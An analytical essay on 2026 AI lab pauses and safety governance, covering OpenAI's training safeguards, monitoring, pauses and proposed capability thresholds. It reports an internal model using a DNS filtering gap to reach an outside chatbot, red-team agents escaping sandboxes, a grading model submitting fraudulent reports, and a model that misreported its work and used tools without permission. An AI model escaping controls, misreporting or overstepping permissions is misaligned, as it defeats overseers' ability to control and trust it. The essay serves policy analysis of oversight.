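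The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the precautions. Developers would measure how often a model recognises tests, and block the run if the figure was too high. They would keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, can alter. They would also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, since rewarding innocent-looking reasoning might teach the model to produce it. These precautions address some of the ways clean results mislead, but they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use inside the company or release to customers. OpenAI described its precautions for those stages in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

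Several senior people, each with a veto, would decide whether the safety case is good enough. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time.

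This is stricter than anything OpenAI had promised before, but everybody with a veto works for the company. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the vetoes and wanted to extend them to the board and ordinary technical staff. He also worried about safety cases built by listing risks, because a developer can answer every item on the list and still miss the risk that matters. He thought full implementation would be a great improvement but still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

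Vetoes also need people who feel free to use them. Around the time OpenAI published the guidelines, it fired three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for their safety concerns. The researchers warned that the firings could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, which is a reason for someone outside the company to examine the evidence too.

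### The company pauses of 2026

The 2026 halts were narrower and shorter than the pause FLI had asked for, and in each case a company stopped alone. But they are the only times since the letter that leading laboratories have stopped work on advanced models, improved their precautions and started again, which is the sequence FLI had in mind.

| Company and period | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
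|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, from July | Break-ins during tests that the company had misconfigured | Outside cyber evaluations and the riskier training environments | Several weeks |
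| OpenAI, September | An internal model got past internet controls on 20 September | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models with tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results for GPT-6.1 Astra on alignment tests | The model's planned release | Cancelled |

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

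The company used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet and from one another, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Software now monitored the model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covered. The delay cost money too, and experts who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought that the computing used to investigate the break-in had alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

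These are real precautions, and OpenAI built them in weeks, which counts in favour of FLI's idea that a halt concentrates effort. But OpenAI also decided whether they were good enough for it to go ahead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds, while it was making that decision.

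OpenAI restarted the largest run, for later versions of Astra, on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for hacking, and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

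The new precautions had a serious failure on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. An internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that staff expected never happened, confusion followed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had given its teams 30 minutes for the most serious alerts.

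OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use with tools for its most capable models. It gave models stored copies of web pages in place of the live internet and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the incident. It also had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the improved environments, using code and hints from researchers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed on 1 October.

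OpenAI's September pause ended without the public knowing, although FLI had wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable". OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The exit test was better than August's because OpenAI looked for faults that nobody had yet found. But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves room for difficult routes. It concluded that its protections were sufficient for a restart and admitted that future models might find other gaps. As of 22 October, METR and Redwood had not yet verified that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses found in their own review. On 6 October, five days after the restart, OpenAI's grading model tried to submit its fraudulent reports. Better isolation could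 not have prevented that, because the misbehaviour took place inside the company's own process.

In a post of 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber skills and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it decided for itself when to resume, and it disclosed another incident in September. In mid-August it had said a wider pause for its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

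The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test that stopped something. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described on 1 September as its most aligned model to date. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was separate from those whose training OpenAI had paused.

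Cancelling it set OpenAI back less than it may seem, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. If those versions do better on the same tests, somebody will have to establish whether the training made them more honest or only better at tests of honesty, and that will require tests that were not used to guide the training.

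### The pressure on a company that stops alone

Aguirre had warned that a company pausing until it is satisfied with its own system would come under pressure to start late and finish early. OpenAI's pauses fit that description in several ways. They began after incidents, they lasted 14 and 11 days, and OpenAI later said the second had hurt its competitive position. It also said it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and Anthropic was selling a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's most advanced training was stopped.

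David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay on 3 October describing a similar pressure inside the company. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarizes his complaint that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and his view that laboratories need to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants.

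Competition seems to have shortened the pauses rather than prevented them. OpenAI did things that a company that cared only about the race would not have done. It stopped when no law required it to, kept its largest run on hold longer than the rest, and cancelled a release when a rival was doing well.

The length of a pause is poor evidence of how careful it was. Eleven days may be enough to close a gap in DNS filtering, but it is very little time to learn why a model looked for the gap. OpenAI ended its August and September pauses after improving the barriers around its models. It also changed how it trains them, but nobody outside the company could confirm that the models' inclinations had changed enough. Outsiders cannot tell a quick repair from a hasty restart unless someone independent checks the work first.

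Rivals responded only weakly. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate OpenAI's caution by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He advised against announcing this, because of competition law. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new advanced models (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). FLI's letter was mostly about pretraining, so this delay was closer to its request than OpenAI's were, but it lasted only about a quarter of the six months requested and was one company's decision.

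### Exit rules proposed since 2025

The main proposals since October 2025 have all dropped the fixed term, and they disagree about what should replace it.

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) would lift its prohibition only after broad scientific agreement and strong public buy-in. Like MIRI's draft treaty, it sets no end date. It also takes the decision away from developers, which answers Aguirre's worry, and gives the public a say even if scientists are satisfied.

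Scientists would struggle to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it. They would have to rely on theory and on weaker systems, and if Yudkowsky is right about how badly lessons from those systems carry over, they might never reach an honest consensus. People who think that superintelligence would probably be fatal may consider that the right result. Somebody would also have to define broad agreement. If 70% of researchers were confident and 30% expected disaster, a vote would favour going ahead, but few people would board an aircraft if experts were that divided about its safety. The prohibition also covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep improving their systems up to a line that nobody has drawn precisely, and the statement would depend on people noticing when a developer was about to cross it.

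The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 proposed no exit rule, because they asked for tools to pace AI development, not for a pause. This avoids the argument over how long a halt should last, but critics can fairly ask what would make anyone use the tools. Without an agreed trigger, they may sit unused while every company explains that the moment has not come. The September incident is still a good argument for the letter. If a single company could not stop one of its own training runs until two and a half hours after it spotted a problem, governments and rival companies are certainly not ready to stop many runs at once.

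Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else and promised them the same access as its employees. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Under Amodei's approach, there may be no single restart. Companies would slow down or speed up while outsiders checked whether the precautions were keeping up.

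It matters a great deal what those outsiders can see and do. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought them excellent choices and was glad of the access they had obtained, but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. Each group receives what its particular evaluation needs, which is less than an employee would have. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims:

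1. training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
2. strong tests do not provoke subversion;
3. models have not attempted it in use within the company;
4. monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A safety case needs claims of that kind, and Apollo will examine evidence that no outside test of a finished model could provide. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal limits its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms make it fairly hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result, but they don't let Apollo stop a training run. Six people with four months also cannot follow every run at a company that had to review billions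 of runs to find the Medicare breach.

Companies that coordinate on pace face the competition-law problem that Schuett noticed in 2023. Mowshowitz points out that the problem disappears if the companies act in response to a law or a lawsuit. At the end of September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. Like the pause Aguirre wanted, this one would be conditional and an outsider would judge whether the condition was met, but it would bind only one company. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

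In late November Amodei presented proposals for legislation on the pace of development, and OpenAI published its own plan a few hours later. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's plan includes a series of thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before crossing each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became much more capable than people can understand, and that society should decide how capable to let AI become. The thresholds could move as people came to trust safety techniques more. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that this gets harder as they become more capable.

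This is a chain of conditional pauses, each ending in a demonstration of safety. It also takes on the question that FLI left open in 2023, of how to measure whether a system is more powerful than another. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity comes from the loss L, the score in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, when L is an average per token in natural logarithms:

perplexity = e^L.

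A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity would reflect better training methods as well as bigger machines.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded two of its faults. Laboratories cannot easily compare their figures, partly because they split text into tokens differently and test on different texts. Perplexity also does not capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. A company could therefore make a system much better at hacking or research without bringing it any nearer to the next threshold. OpenAI published past perplexity figures for its models to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code that outsiders cannot check. It left open how anyone would enforce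 the thresholds and what part governments would play, so for now a company would still judge its own demonstration.
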